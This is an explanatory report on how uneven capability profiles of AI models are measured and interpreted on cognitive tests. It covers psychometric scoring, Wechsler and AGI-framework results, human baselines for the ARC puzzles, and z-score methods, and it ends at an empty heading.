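# Interpreting uneven capability profiles in AI systems on cognitive tests

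## What is an uneven capability profile, and why is it surprising?

A capability profile lists a system's scores on several separate abilities, usually next to people's scores. Psychologists have long made such profiles of people, and researchers now make them for AI systems too, especially large language models. These models learn from very large collections of text and, in many current versions, from pictures and video. Their profiles look odd to anyone used to human ones because they combine very high scores with low ones, and the low scores are often on abilities that people have from early childhood.

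For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 research-level mathematics problems, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page by Epoch AI, the research group behind the test. The same model scored only 53.6% on 522 questions about everyday pictures and video clips in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The questions include whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars and why a person in a clip stops running after a bus. Twenty people who answered in the same free-form format scored 93.1%.

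Both figures need caveats. Guo and colleagues kept only questions whose answers their reviewers unanimously agreed on, which is bound to raise the human score. And 98% on Tier 4 is far from mastery of mathematical research. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%. The contrast still holds, because it would be very hard to find a person who can solve nearly all of Tier 4 but misjudges almost half of a set of ordinary street and household scenes.

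### How a test of human ability works

The two percentages do not yet make a profile, because a percentage depends on the difficulty of the questions as much as on the test-taker's ability. Psychologists had the same problem when testing people, and solved it by comparing each person's score with other people's.

A human cognitive test starts from a construct, the ability that its designers want to measure and cannot observe directly, such as working memory or quantitative reasoning. The designers write items, single questions or small tasks that ought to call on the construct. The number of correct items is the raw score, which means little by itself. So the designers first give the test to a large sample of people who represent some population, often one age group at a time, and the results of that sample become the norms. A person's percentile is the percentage of the norm group that scored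 lower. The standard score expresses the same comparison as a distance from the average:

standard score = 100 + 15 × (raw score − norm group's mean) ÷ norm group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. If the norm group averages 25 items out of 40 with a standard deviation of 4, someone with 33 correct items is two standard deviations above the mean and has a standard score of 130. When scores follow the usual bell curve, standard scores and percentiles match up as follows.

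| Standard score | Standard deviations from the mean | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | −2 | 2nd |
| 85 | −1 | 16th |
| 100 | 0 | 50th |
| 115 | +1 | 84th |
| 130 | +2 | 98th |

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) applied the same arithmetic to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google AI model from 2025. The model scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean on the AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest for school students, and 1.02 below the mean on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles with coloured grids. On the scale above, those are standard scores of about 130 and 85. If anything, 130 is too low, because the mathematics norms describe people whom Morris and colleagues class as experts.

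### Why one score predicts another

A score of 130 next to one of 85 is strange only because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and later research has confirmed it many times. The strength of such a link is measured by a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means that the two scores have no linear relationship and 1 means that one score can be predicted exactly from the other. Correlations between the parts of a standard intelligence test are nearly always positive, and values around 0.5 are common.

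Spearman attributed the pattern to a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between different tests. Psychologists still disagree about whether this factor is a real mental resource that every test draws on or a summary of many overlapping abilities. The dispute hardly matters for predicting one score from another, because the scores are correlated either way.

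Suppose that scores on a mathematics test and a test of visual puzzles correlate at 0.5 among adults. Someone who scores 130 in mathematics is two standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying that distance by the correlation gives a predicted puzzle score one standard deviation above the mean, or 115. The actual puzzle scores of people with 130 in mathematics scatter around 115 with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.5²), which is about 13. Only about 1% of them score 85 or less on the puzzles, compared with 16% of all adults. If the correlation were zero, the figure would be 16% for both groups, and the mathematics score would not help predict the puzzle score.

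Gemini 2.5 Pro had roughly this one-in-a-hundred pair of scores. Morris and colleagues calculated that its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 134 and 107 on the same two tests, a combination that would not be unusual in a person. An unusual profile can therefore become ordinary within one model generation, at least on two tests.

A correlation describes how the members of a population differ from one another, and the population here is people, who have the same kind of brain, go through childhood and receive broadly similar schooling. An AI system is not a member of that population, so the figure of 0.5 does not justify predicting one of its scores from another. *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on what language models can and cannot do, goes further and claims that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI. That is too sweeping as a general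 law, because correlations between abilities can also be computed for AI systems and may turn out positive. But the essay is right that the human correlations cannot simply be applied to AI.

The correlations are also stronger between some tests than others, which matters for deciding which abilities a profile should list separately. For instance, tests of vocabulary and general knowledge correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of mental rotation. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory uses such clusters to group dozens of narrow human abilities into broad ones, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, working memory, visual processing and processing speed. John Carroll's version puts a general factor above these, but John Horn rejected that layer. The groupings come from human test scores, but Morris and colleagues see a practical advantage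 in using a scheme like this to describe AI systems, because ten to twenty broad categories are enough to show peaks and dips and few enough to read.

### Abilities that come first

Correlations explain only part of the surprise. Intelligence tests for adults do not ask how many mugs are on a table, because practically every adult would answer correctly. An item that everyone passes cannot correlate with anything, because scores on it do not vary. We instead expect a good mathematician to be able to count mugs because of the order in which people acquire abilities.

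Children follow objects with their eyes before they can name them, count small collections before they add, and add before they do algebra. Some later skills build directly on earlier ones, and others just develop later in every ordinary childhood. In either case, an advanced skill is normally such strong evidence of the basic abilities that teachers and employers don't check for them. Employers don't test engineering applicants, for example, on whether an object still exists when it is hidden behind a screen.

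Developmental psychologists call the earliest layer core knowledge. Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler argued in 2007 that infants have a few separate systems for representing objects, small numbers, space and other agents with goals. Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long infants look at events. Babies a few months old tend to look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, or when one doll and one more doll appear to make a single doll, and experimenters take the longer look as a sign that the event violated an expectation. Researchers dispute whether this knowledge is innate. Critics say babies may learn it from a few months of experience, or that they react to some simpler visual novelty in the display. Both sides accept that these abilities come early and that nearly everyone has them, and the surprise about AI systems depends only on those two points.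 Guo and colleagues drew on the idea of core knowledge when they sorted their picture and video questions into domains.

Questions that are harder for people can be easier for AI systems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of elementary question, although they had picked the questions to make at least one model fail. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved.

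### What a score can be evidence of

The argument so far assumes that a test score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. The extent to which it does is called construct validity. For human tests, psychologists gather evidence of construct validity over years. They check that a test correlates with other tests of the same construct, correlates less with tests of different constructs, and predicts the school or work outcomes it should. All of this evidence concerns people. The Yale Review points out that designers of human exams could assume no candidate had memorized large parts of the internet, an assumption that fails for language models.

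Even the names of the constructs may not carry over from people to AI systems. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes almost no agreement among participants in a Stanford workshop on AI measurement about how to define "reasoning" in an AI system, or whether such systems have that kind of property at all. One of the organizers, Olawale Salaudeen, warned there of the jingle fallacy, psychologists' term for assuming that two different things are the same because they share a name. A reader could easily make this mistake with a column headed "working memory" in a table of AI scores.

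Contamination is the best-known reason to doubt the high scores in a profile. It means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, so a right answer may come from memory. The Yale Review gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. To prevent this, FrontierMath's makers keep nearly all of its problems private, although Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

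Contamination cannot account for the whole upper end of the profile, because the training data contains no solution to copy for a problem that no one has solved. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two mathematical organizations, including the one behind Lean, confirmed the proof the next day. The high scores in mathematics therefore reflect some real ability, even if memory accounts for part of any particular score.

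### From Moravec's observation to "jaggedness"

Uneven capability profiles are older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that they could not match a one-year-old's perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Two tests from January 2026 show a similar pattern in current models. *KidVis* (2026), which covers ten kinds of visual task at a child's level, explicitly invokes Moravec, and *BabyVision* (2026) describes models that excel at doctoral-level questions but struggle with visual tasks that young children find effortless. In Moravec's day, separate programs played draughts and steered robots, so it was unsurprising that a draughts program could not see. Today a single model produces both the high score and the low one, so the unevenness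 needs a new explanation.

The weak points have also changed. Morris and colleagues recall that when OpenAI researchers described GPT-3 in 2020, the model handled complex language tasks well but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Six years later, models' strongest results are in mathematics.

The term "jagged" comes from a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which reported a field experiment on how AI affects professionals' work. They described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside the boundary of what AI can do and others outside it. How hard a task seems to people is a poor guide to which side it is on. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the models themselves, and it is still in use.

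People's abilities are uneven too. If ten abilities all correlate with each other at 0.5, the average gap between a person's best and worst standard score is about 33 points. People are also uneven as a species, since almost everyone can recognize a face in an instant and almost no one can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head. Standard scores hide this second kind of unevenness because they set the human average at 100 on every test, however well or badly people do the task in absolute terms. Morris and colleagues define jaggedness relative to people, so a system is jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. Under this definition, a system that falls short of people by the same distance on every test is smooth.

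## What do the measured profiles look like?

One way to measure an AI system's profile is to give it a battery of tests made for people. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models from 2024 with the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the test clinicians use most often to measure adult intelligence. The models were GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic.

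### Words and pictures in 2024

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues turned the Wechsler items into text and picture prompts, and clinical psychologists scored the answers by the usual rules. For verbal comprehension, the models defined words, explained how two things are alike, and answered questions about general knowledge and everyday social rules. For working memory, they repeated and reordered digits and letters and solved arithmetic problems. For perceptual reasoning, they completed patterns, picked the pieces that make up a shape, balanced pictured scales, and named the missing part of a picture. The researchers left out the subtests that require hands, such as copying symbols, so they could not score processing speed.

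Standard scores were on a scale from 50 to 150. Five of the six models scored between 136 and 145 on verbal comprehension, which is the 99th percentile or higher. All six scored between 139 and 150 on working memory. Five of the six scored between 50 and 58 on perceptual reasoning, which is below the 1st percentile.

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest possible score on working memory and the lowest possible score on perceptual reasoning. If two scores correlate at 0.5 among people, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 15 points, so this 100-point gap is nearly seven standard deviations, far beyond ordinary variation among people. The real gap may have been wider, because a test loses information when it is too easy or too hard for the test-taker. Psychologists call these ceiling and floor effects, and this profile shows both.

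Two models partly broke the pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 on perceptual reasoning (10th percentile), with an exactly average result on the pictured scales. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 114 on verbal comprehension because its word definitions were at the 9th percentile, even though its general knowledge was above the 99.9th. All six models got the lowest score on naming the missing part of a picture.

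Another intelligence test put the visual ability of similar models much higher. Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, tested 18 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, on 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual puzzles. They estimated an IQ, a standard score for overall intelligence, of about 125 on text questions and about 103 on visual ones. Both studies found language ahead of vision, but 103 is slightly above the human average, and most of the Wechsler perceptual scores were about three standard deviations lower. The studies tested different sets of models, which may explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. The measured size of a model's visual weakness evidently depends a great deal on which visual puzzles the testers choose.

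Even the 103 is an average of very different results. Every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden inside an overlapping figure, according to *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on the study. The models also did poorly with numbers. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly but 53% of the numerical ones, and no model scored above 20% on puzzles with a missing number. Average IQs rose with model size, from 89 for the smallest to 131 for the largest, but the gains were uneven across sections.

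The instructions a company gives a model also affected the scores. Abdelkarim and colleagues tested three modes of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which Petrova describes as the same underlying software with different hidden instructions. The "creative" mode did best, with an estimated IQ of up to 132, and the "balanced" mode did worst. A profile therefore depends on how a system is configured as well as on the underlying model.

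Petrova's report uses the present tense to describe what AI models struggle with, but it appeared in June 2026, when GPT-4 was more than three years old. The Wechsler scores came out in May 2026 and are nearly as dated. Both sets of scores record well how uneven AI systems were in 2024, but they are a poor guide to any system on sale now.

### Has vision caught up?

Because the Wechsler scale could not measure much further progress, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a second battery, the AIQ Benchmark. It has nine subtests with 428 multiple-choice items, many of them far harder than anything in a test for people. The longest sequences have nine digits on the Wechsler scale and 1,600 symbols on the AIQ. The researchers tested six Gemini models, from Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) to Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), and six OpenAI models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4. They show the OpenAI results only as a graph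 and describe a similar unevenness in visual reasoning.

The verbal and memory tests soon became too easy. Gemini 1.5 Flash already chose the right definition for 95.7% of 184 words, and rare words gave the models no more trouble than common ones. On the four memory tests it scored between 39% and 67%, but Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro made no mistakes at all. (Whether reordering digits that stay in the prompt has much to do with memory is a separate problem.)

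The most informative part of the battery is a pair of algebra tests. Each item involves up to four balanced scales holding coloured shapes, and the model has to work out which shapes would balance the last one. Both tests use the same mathematics, but one describes the scales in words and the other shows them in a picture. There are two other visual tests. In pattern completion, the model picks the missing piece of a puzzle, and in anomaly detection, it identifies what is missing from a scene, such as a person's nose or the straps of a backpack.

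| Gemini model | Algebra in text | Algebra in pictures | Pattern completion | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46.2% | 30.8% | 28.9% | 53.1% |
| 1.5 Pro | 61.5% | 28.2% | 35.6% | 55.1% |
| 2.5 Flash | 87.2% | 69.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| 2.5 Pro | 89.7% | 69.2% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| 3.0 Flash | 94.9% | 92.3% | 84.4% | 69.4% |
| 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 97.4% | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| *Blind guessing* | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
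| *Number of items* | 39 | 39 | 45 | 49 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models reason much better in language than in pictures. They call the weakness in anomaly detection a "fundamental architectural bottleneck" and suspect that more data and computing power may not remove it. Their results support a weaker conclusion. In the middle generations, the text version of the algebra test was ahead by 33 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about 20 for 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 items right in both versions. Over the six models, scores rose 67 points on the picture version and 51 on the text version, so performance on the picture version improved later but caught up.

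This pair deserves more weight than the other columns because it keeps the difficulty of the problem roughly constant while changing how the model receives it. No similar pairing links pattern completion or anomaly detection to a verbal test, so a score of 80% on one and 97% on the other may mean only that the designers wrote harder items for the first. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also report no human scores on the new tests, so 80% could be below, at or above what people would get. Scores on both versions of the algebra test are now close to the ceiling, though, and a difference might reappear on harder puzzles.

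Anomaly detection improved more slowly than the rest. It stayed flat across the first three models, through Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rose from 26 to 39 correct answers out of 49 over the next three. Two sets of 49 answers with the same underlying accuracy would differ by that much only about four times in a thousand, so the rise is probably real.

Many of the other differences are too small to interpret because the tests are so short. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro on pattern completion, roughly the range of true scores that fit the result, runs from 67% to 89%. Its apparent decline from 3.0 Flash on this test amounts to two items. For the perfect memory scores, the researchers report an interval from 100% to 100% because they estimated uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the observed answers, none of which were wrong. This understates the uncertainty, since a model whose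 true accuracy was 85% would still get 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty.

Multiple choice also inflates low scores. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the share of items that it knows is

adjusted score = (observed score − chance score) ÷ (1 − chance score)

This adjustment lowers Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 53% to 37% on anomaly detection and from 29% to 11% on pattern completion. On picture algebra, the confidence intervals of both 1.5 models include 20%, so these models may have been guessing throughout. Gemini 3.1 Pro's adjusted scores are 75% on pattern completion and 73% on anomaly detection, so there is little reason to single out anomaly detection as the deeper problem.

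The answer format may also explain some of the 2024 results. Gemini 1.5 Flash got the lowest possible Wechsler score for naming what is missing from a picture, but it scored well above chance when it could choose from four options. It scored at the 9th percentile when it had to define words itself, but it was nearly perfect at recognizing the definitions of rarer words. The items also differed, so these comparisons are rough. Still, the Wechsler scores probably understated the model's word knowledge and visual ability.

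### Memory, sound and speed

Words and pictures cover only some of the abilities in CHC theory, the classification described earlier. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten domains taken from that theory. The paper aims to give a measurable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI that can match a well-educated adult in both range and skill. Each domain is worth ten points, and a total of 100 represents such an adult.

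| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding rules, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts, some fluency tasks |
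| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, part of the rest |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, speech sounds, part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | All but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

These are not standard scores, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not rank the models within a norm group. Scores stop rising at the level of an educated adult, so the profile shows weaknesses but not the full extent of strengths. A full ten in mathematics could describe a competent graduate or something far beyond one. The scoring also involves judgement, since the framework is a list of tasks with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach their own estimates. A difference of a point or two in one domain should therefore not count for much.

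Some of the zeros have a trivial cause, which is that the GPT-4 they scored could not take in or produce images or sound. It therefore could not earn points for vision or hearing and could earn only two of the ten for working memory. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 added, 12 came from tasks with images and sound, seven from reasoning, six from mathematics, four from reading and writing, and one from general knowledge. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, for planning and for working out what other people know. It got half the points for inferring rules from examples and none for a card-sorting task in which the test-taker has to discover an unannounced rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

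In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Laura Hiscott explained several of the low scores. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and people 88.9% on average. On MindCube, which tests memory for locations, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below the human average. The best models were barely better than chance at judging whether a video showed something physically possible. On Raven's matrices, a classic test of visual patterns, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the same problems as text. Khoja and Hiscott take this as a sign that the models have more trouble seeing the problem than solving it. The later Gemini results on picture algebra fit that reading.

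The score for long-term memory retrieval combines fluency in listing ideas and associations with the ability to avoid making up facts. Both models earned four of six points for fluency but none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts without internet access. Khoja and Hiscott note that Anthropic's Claude models did this far less often, so this part of GPT-5's profile doesn't describe AI systems of its time in general.

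Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero. The tasks are ordinary, such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day or summarizing the draft of a novel from the day before. The models' parameters did not change after training, so they retained nothing from one session to the next. Developers got around this by putting long records into the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them too costly and unreliable for work that takes weeks. The zero depends, though, on what counts as part of the system, because a model that keeps notes and rereads them can do some of these tasks even if its parameters never change.

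GPT-5's speed is similarly mixed. It reads, writes and calculates much faster than people do, but is slower at some tasks involving sound, images or a mouse. Its speed score of three out of ten therefore combines a very large advantage in three tasks with a disadvantage in most of the others. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile because a single total can mislead. A system could score 90 overall with zero for memory storage and be badly impaired in practice.

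### Knowledge of oneself and others

These batteries provide little evidence about whether a system can judge its own knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this along with self-knowledge, social understanding and awareness of the situation. The researchers divided the four areas into 15 functions and gave 14,381 questions to 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one task, a model states how confident it is in an answer, and the researchers compare its confidence with how often it is right. In another, it reads a story and works out what one character thinks another believes.

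For comparison, 12 engineers, 12 doctoral students and 12 high-school students answered 153 of the questions. The engineers averaged 66.7 out of 100, the doctoral students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9. Despite similar totals, the models and people had different patterns of scores. The median model was well behind even the weakest human group on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and further behind on self-awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on every function.

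The human lead in self-awareness is less well supported than it first appears. Li and colleagues left two of the four functions out of the human test because they made no sense for people. For a third, recognizing one's own writing, they set the human score at 100 because people in a pilot study found it so easy. That leaves a lead based on one measured function and one assumed perfect score. The results for social understanding are inconsistent. Li and colleagues report that the median model beat the best human group by 26.9% in this area, but also that the only individual function on which it beat people belongs to a different area. The human lead in metacognition has neither problem.

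AwarenessBench also compares the range of scores among people and among models. Averaged over the functions, the range was 9.44 points for the human groups and 45.27 for the models. Li and colleagues take this to mean that human performance is tightly clustered and model performance is dispersed. The range appears to be the gap between the highest and lowest scorers on each function. If so, it measures how much test-takers differ from one another, and a model could score far from the others on every function and still have a perfectly even profile.

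The comparison is also lopsided because it sets the averages of three groups of people against the scores of 18 individual models. An average of 12 people varies about 3.5 times less than a single person's score. A range also grows with the number of scores in it. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 3.6 standard deviations for 18 scores and 1.7 for three. So if individual people varied as much as individual models, and the three groups did not really differ, the models' range would be about seven times the human one, which is more than the reported ratio of 4.8. These figures therefore do not show that models vary more than people, though they may well do so.

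Models with higher overall scores tended to be worse at listing the conditions they had used to solve a problem. They were also less consistent when the researchers asked the same personal question ten times, such as which ice cream flavour they liked best. Being worse at listing conditions could matter to anyone who relies on a model's account of its own reasoning. Inconsistency about ice cream is harder to see as a missing ability, because language models have never tasted ice cream.

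### Which gaps have closed

Models scored higher on language than on vision in all four batteries that covered both, and verbal knowledge was at or near the top of each profile. This pattern is robust for models from 2023 to 2025, but estimates of the size of the gap for the 2024 generation range from about 20 IQ points to the full length of the Wechsler scale.

GPT-4 was weak at numerical work in two separate studies, but GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics two years later. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed on long digit sequences, which its successors handle easily. Models now do equally well on algebra in words and algebra in pictures, at least at the difficulty Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested. These gaps closed within about two years, so even a deep dip in a profile may not be permanent.

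Adapting to unknown rules may belong on the same list. GPT-5 failed the card-sorting task in 2025. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports how GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, a harder test of much the same kind. In each of its unfamiliar interactive environments, the player has to discover the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that runs a model during a test, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

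Vision still lags in some areas. Astra's poor results on everyday scenes show that a model can excel at abstract puzzles and still misread a street. There is no comparable recent figure for memory across sessions. The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd expects GPT-5.4 with suitable software around it to beat GPT-5's total of 57, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100. His estimate is plausible, but it is a forecast. The AGI Society also found that no one had directly tested Astra on several proposed components of general intelligence. People therefore still cite the complete ten-domain profile of GPT-5, a model from August 2025.

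## How is a profile calculated, and how far do the choices shape it?

Anyone who builds a capability profile has to decide which abilities to list, which people to compare the system with, and how to put scores from unrelated tests on one scale. Many researchers then reduce the profile to a single number. These decisions have no single right answer, and some can change the result more than a new generation of models does.

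### Choosing the categories

Morris and colleagues compare three kinds of category. One kind, cognitive abilities such as reasoning and memory, comes from research on people and gives a short list. But a list of human abilities may leave out skills that only machines have, and researchers have not yet shown that a model with high cognitive scores does well at practical work.

Practical skills, such as coding or writing, mean more to someone choosing a model for a job, and many AI tests already measure them. But there are a great many such skills. O*NET, an American government database of occupations, lists 232 work activities, and ESCO, a European equivalent, lists about 14,000 skills. A readable profile can include only some of them, and any particular selection is hard to defend on principle.

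Deployed impacts are the tasks for which people and businesses use AI. Policymakers may care most about these, but a profile of them is always somewhat out of date, because a task appears in the records only after people start using AI for it. The economic value of each task also varies by time and place.

Two lists of cognitive abilities can give different impressions of the same system. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and holding back a wrong response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Hendrycks and colleagues have separate domains for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. GPT-5 earned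 29 of the 30 points in those three domains but 28 of the other 70. Burnell and colleagues count world knowledge as part of memory, and mathematics would presumably come under problem solving, so GPT-5's best results would make up a smaller share of a profile based on their list.

Burnell and colleagues also set out a three-stage protocol. Evaluators test the system on a broad set of tasks, give people the same tasks, and then work out where the system falls among the people on each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty so that a failure points to a specific weakness. The tasks for each faculty should vary in format and difficulty, since a quirk of format can raise or lower a score. The tests should be held-out, with questions that stay private, and an independent party should audit the tasks and results. So far the protocol is a plan, which Burnell and colleagues illustrate with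 three hypothetical systems. They consider existing tests inadequate for profiling real systems because many are public and few cover attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition.

### Choosing the people

For the human baseline, Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Participants should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. Morris and colleagues allow either typical adults or experts, but consider experts the more useful comparison where safety or jobs are at stake. For example, someone worried about cyberattacks wants to know how a model compares with skilled programmers.

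Few tests come with a baseline of this quality. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 vision and language tests, 52 of which had no human baseline. Of the other 49, only one gave a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, would have developers state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and how the human test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline would have to explain why.

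The ARC puzzles, in which the test-taker infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new coloured grid, show how much can depend on these details. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 1,700 online workers on puzzles from the first version, ARC-AGI-1. On the harder half, people solved 64.2% on average within three attempts. At least one person solved 98.8% of the same puzzles, but about ten people tried each one, so this figure reflects the best result from a group of ten rather than the performance of a typical person. Many participants also quit early. Counting the puzzles they skipped as failed would lower the average to 55.9%, and counting them as solved would raise it to 68.9%.

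ARC-AGI-2, the next version, has a similar ambiguity. The LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated* traces the human scores on the official leaderboard to their sources. The 98% for ARC-AGI-1 was one person's result. The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 meant that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle, usually nine or ten, had solved at least part of it. The average participant solved about 53% or less of the puzzles used to rank AI systems. Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, far above the average participant but below the official human score.

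The two figures are compatible. If nine people each have a 53% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will solve it about 99% of the time. The designers also kept only puzzles that met the two-person rule, which guaranteed the score of 100%.

For ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public. The organization calls the test "100% solvable by humans" because each environment was beaten by at least two people. But its table for the 25 public environments lists 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions, a success rate of 42%. ARC Prize had also revised or dropped environments that were too hard.

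Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many actions a player needs compared with a human reference. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed that reference from the second-best player on each level to the median player. This change and a higher cap on the score for each level together raised scores by only half a percentage point. The new reference had a larger effect on what a perfect score means, because a system can now get one by matching the median player.

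### Putting the scores on one scale

Burnell and colleagues use percentiles. Morris and colleagues use z-scores, which count standard deviations from the human mean, and limit how extreme they can get:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) ÷ σ))

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human mean and σ is the human standard deviation. Morris and colleagues cap results at C in either direction and set C at 3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman score could outweigh the rest of the profile. They admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th percentile of people (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1).

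Their worked example uses the two Gemini models and two tests from the start of the report, the AIME mathematics contest and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

| Model and test | Model's score | Human mean | Human standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 13.20 of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, puzzles | 41% | 64.2% | 22.8% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics | 14.25 of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 2.29 |
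| Gemini 3 Pro, puzzles | 75% | 64.2% | 22.8% | 0.47 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the two tests shrank by more than 60% in percentiles, from about 80 points to about 30, but by 40% in z-scores. High scores bunch together near the top of the percentile scale, so the older model's mathematics score was already close to the maximum on that scale.

Percentiles are easier to read, but they can make a normal profile look deficient. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". But if ten abilities all correlate at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all of them, so most people would also have significant cognitive weaknesses by this standard. It would be fairer to compare a system's whole profile with the profiles of individual people.

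Scores from many tasks must also be combined into one score for each faculty. The simplest method is to average them. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker, may be more informative. With either method, they want the profile to show its uncertainty, because the tasks may be poor or too alike, the tasks may measure something other than the intended faculty, and the system may answer differently each time. Repeating the test measures only the last of these sources of uncertainty, so a narrow margin of error from repeated runs can give false confidence.

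### One number for unevenness

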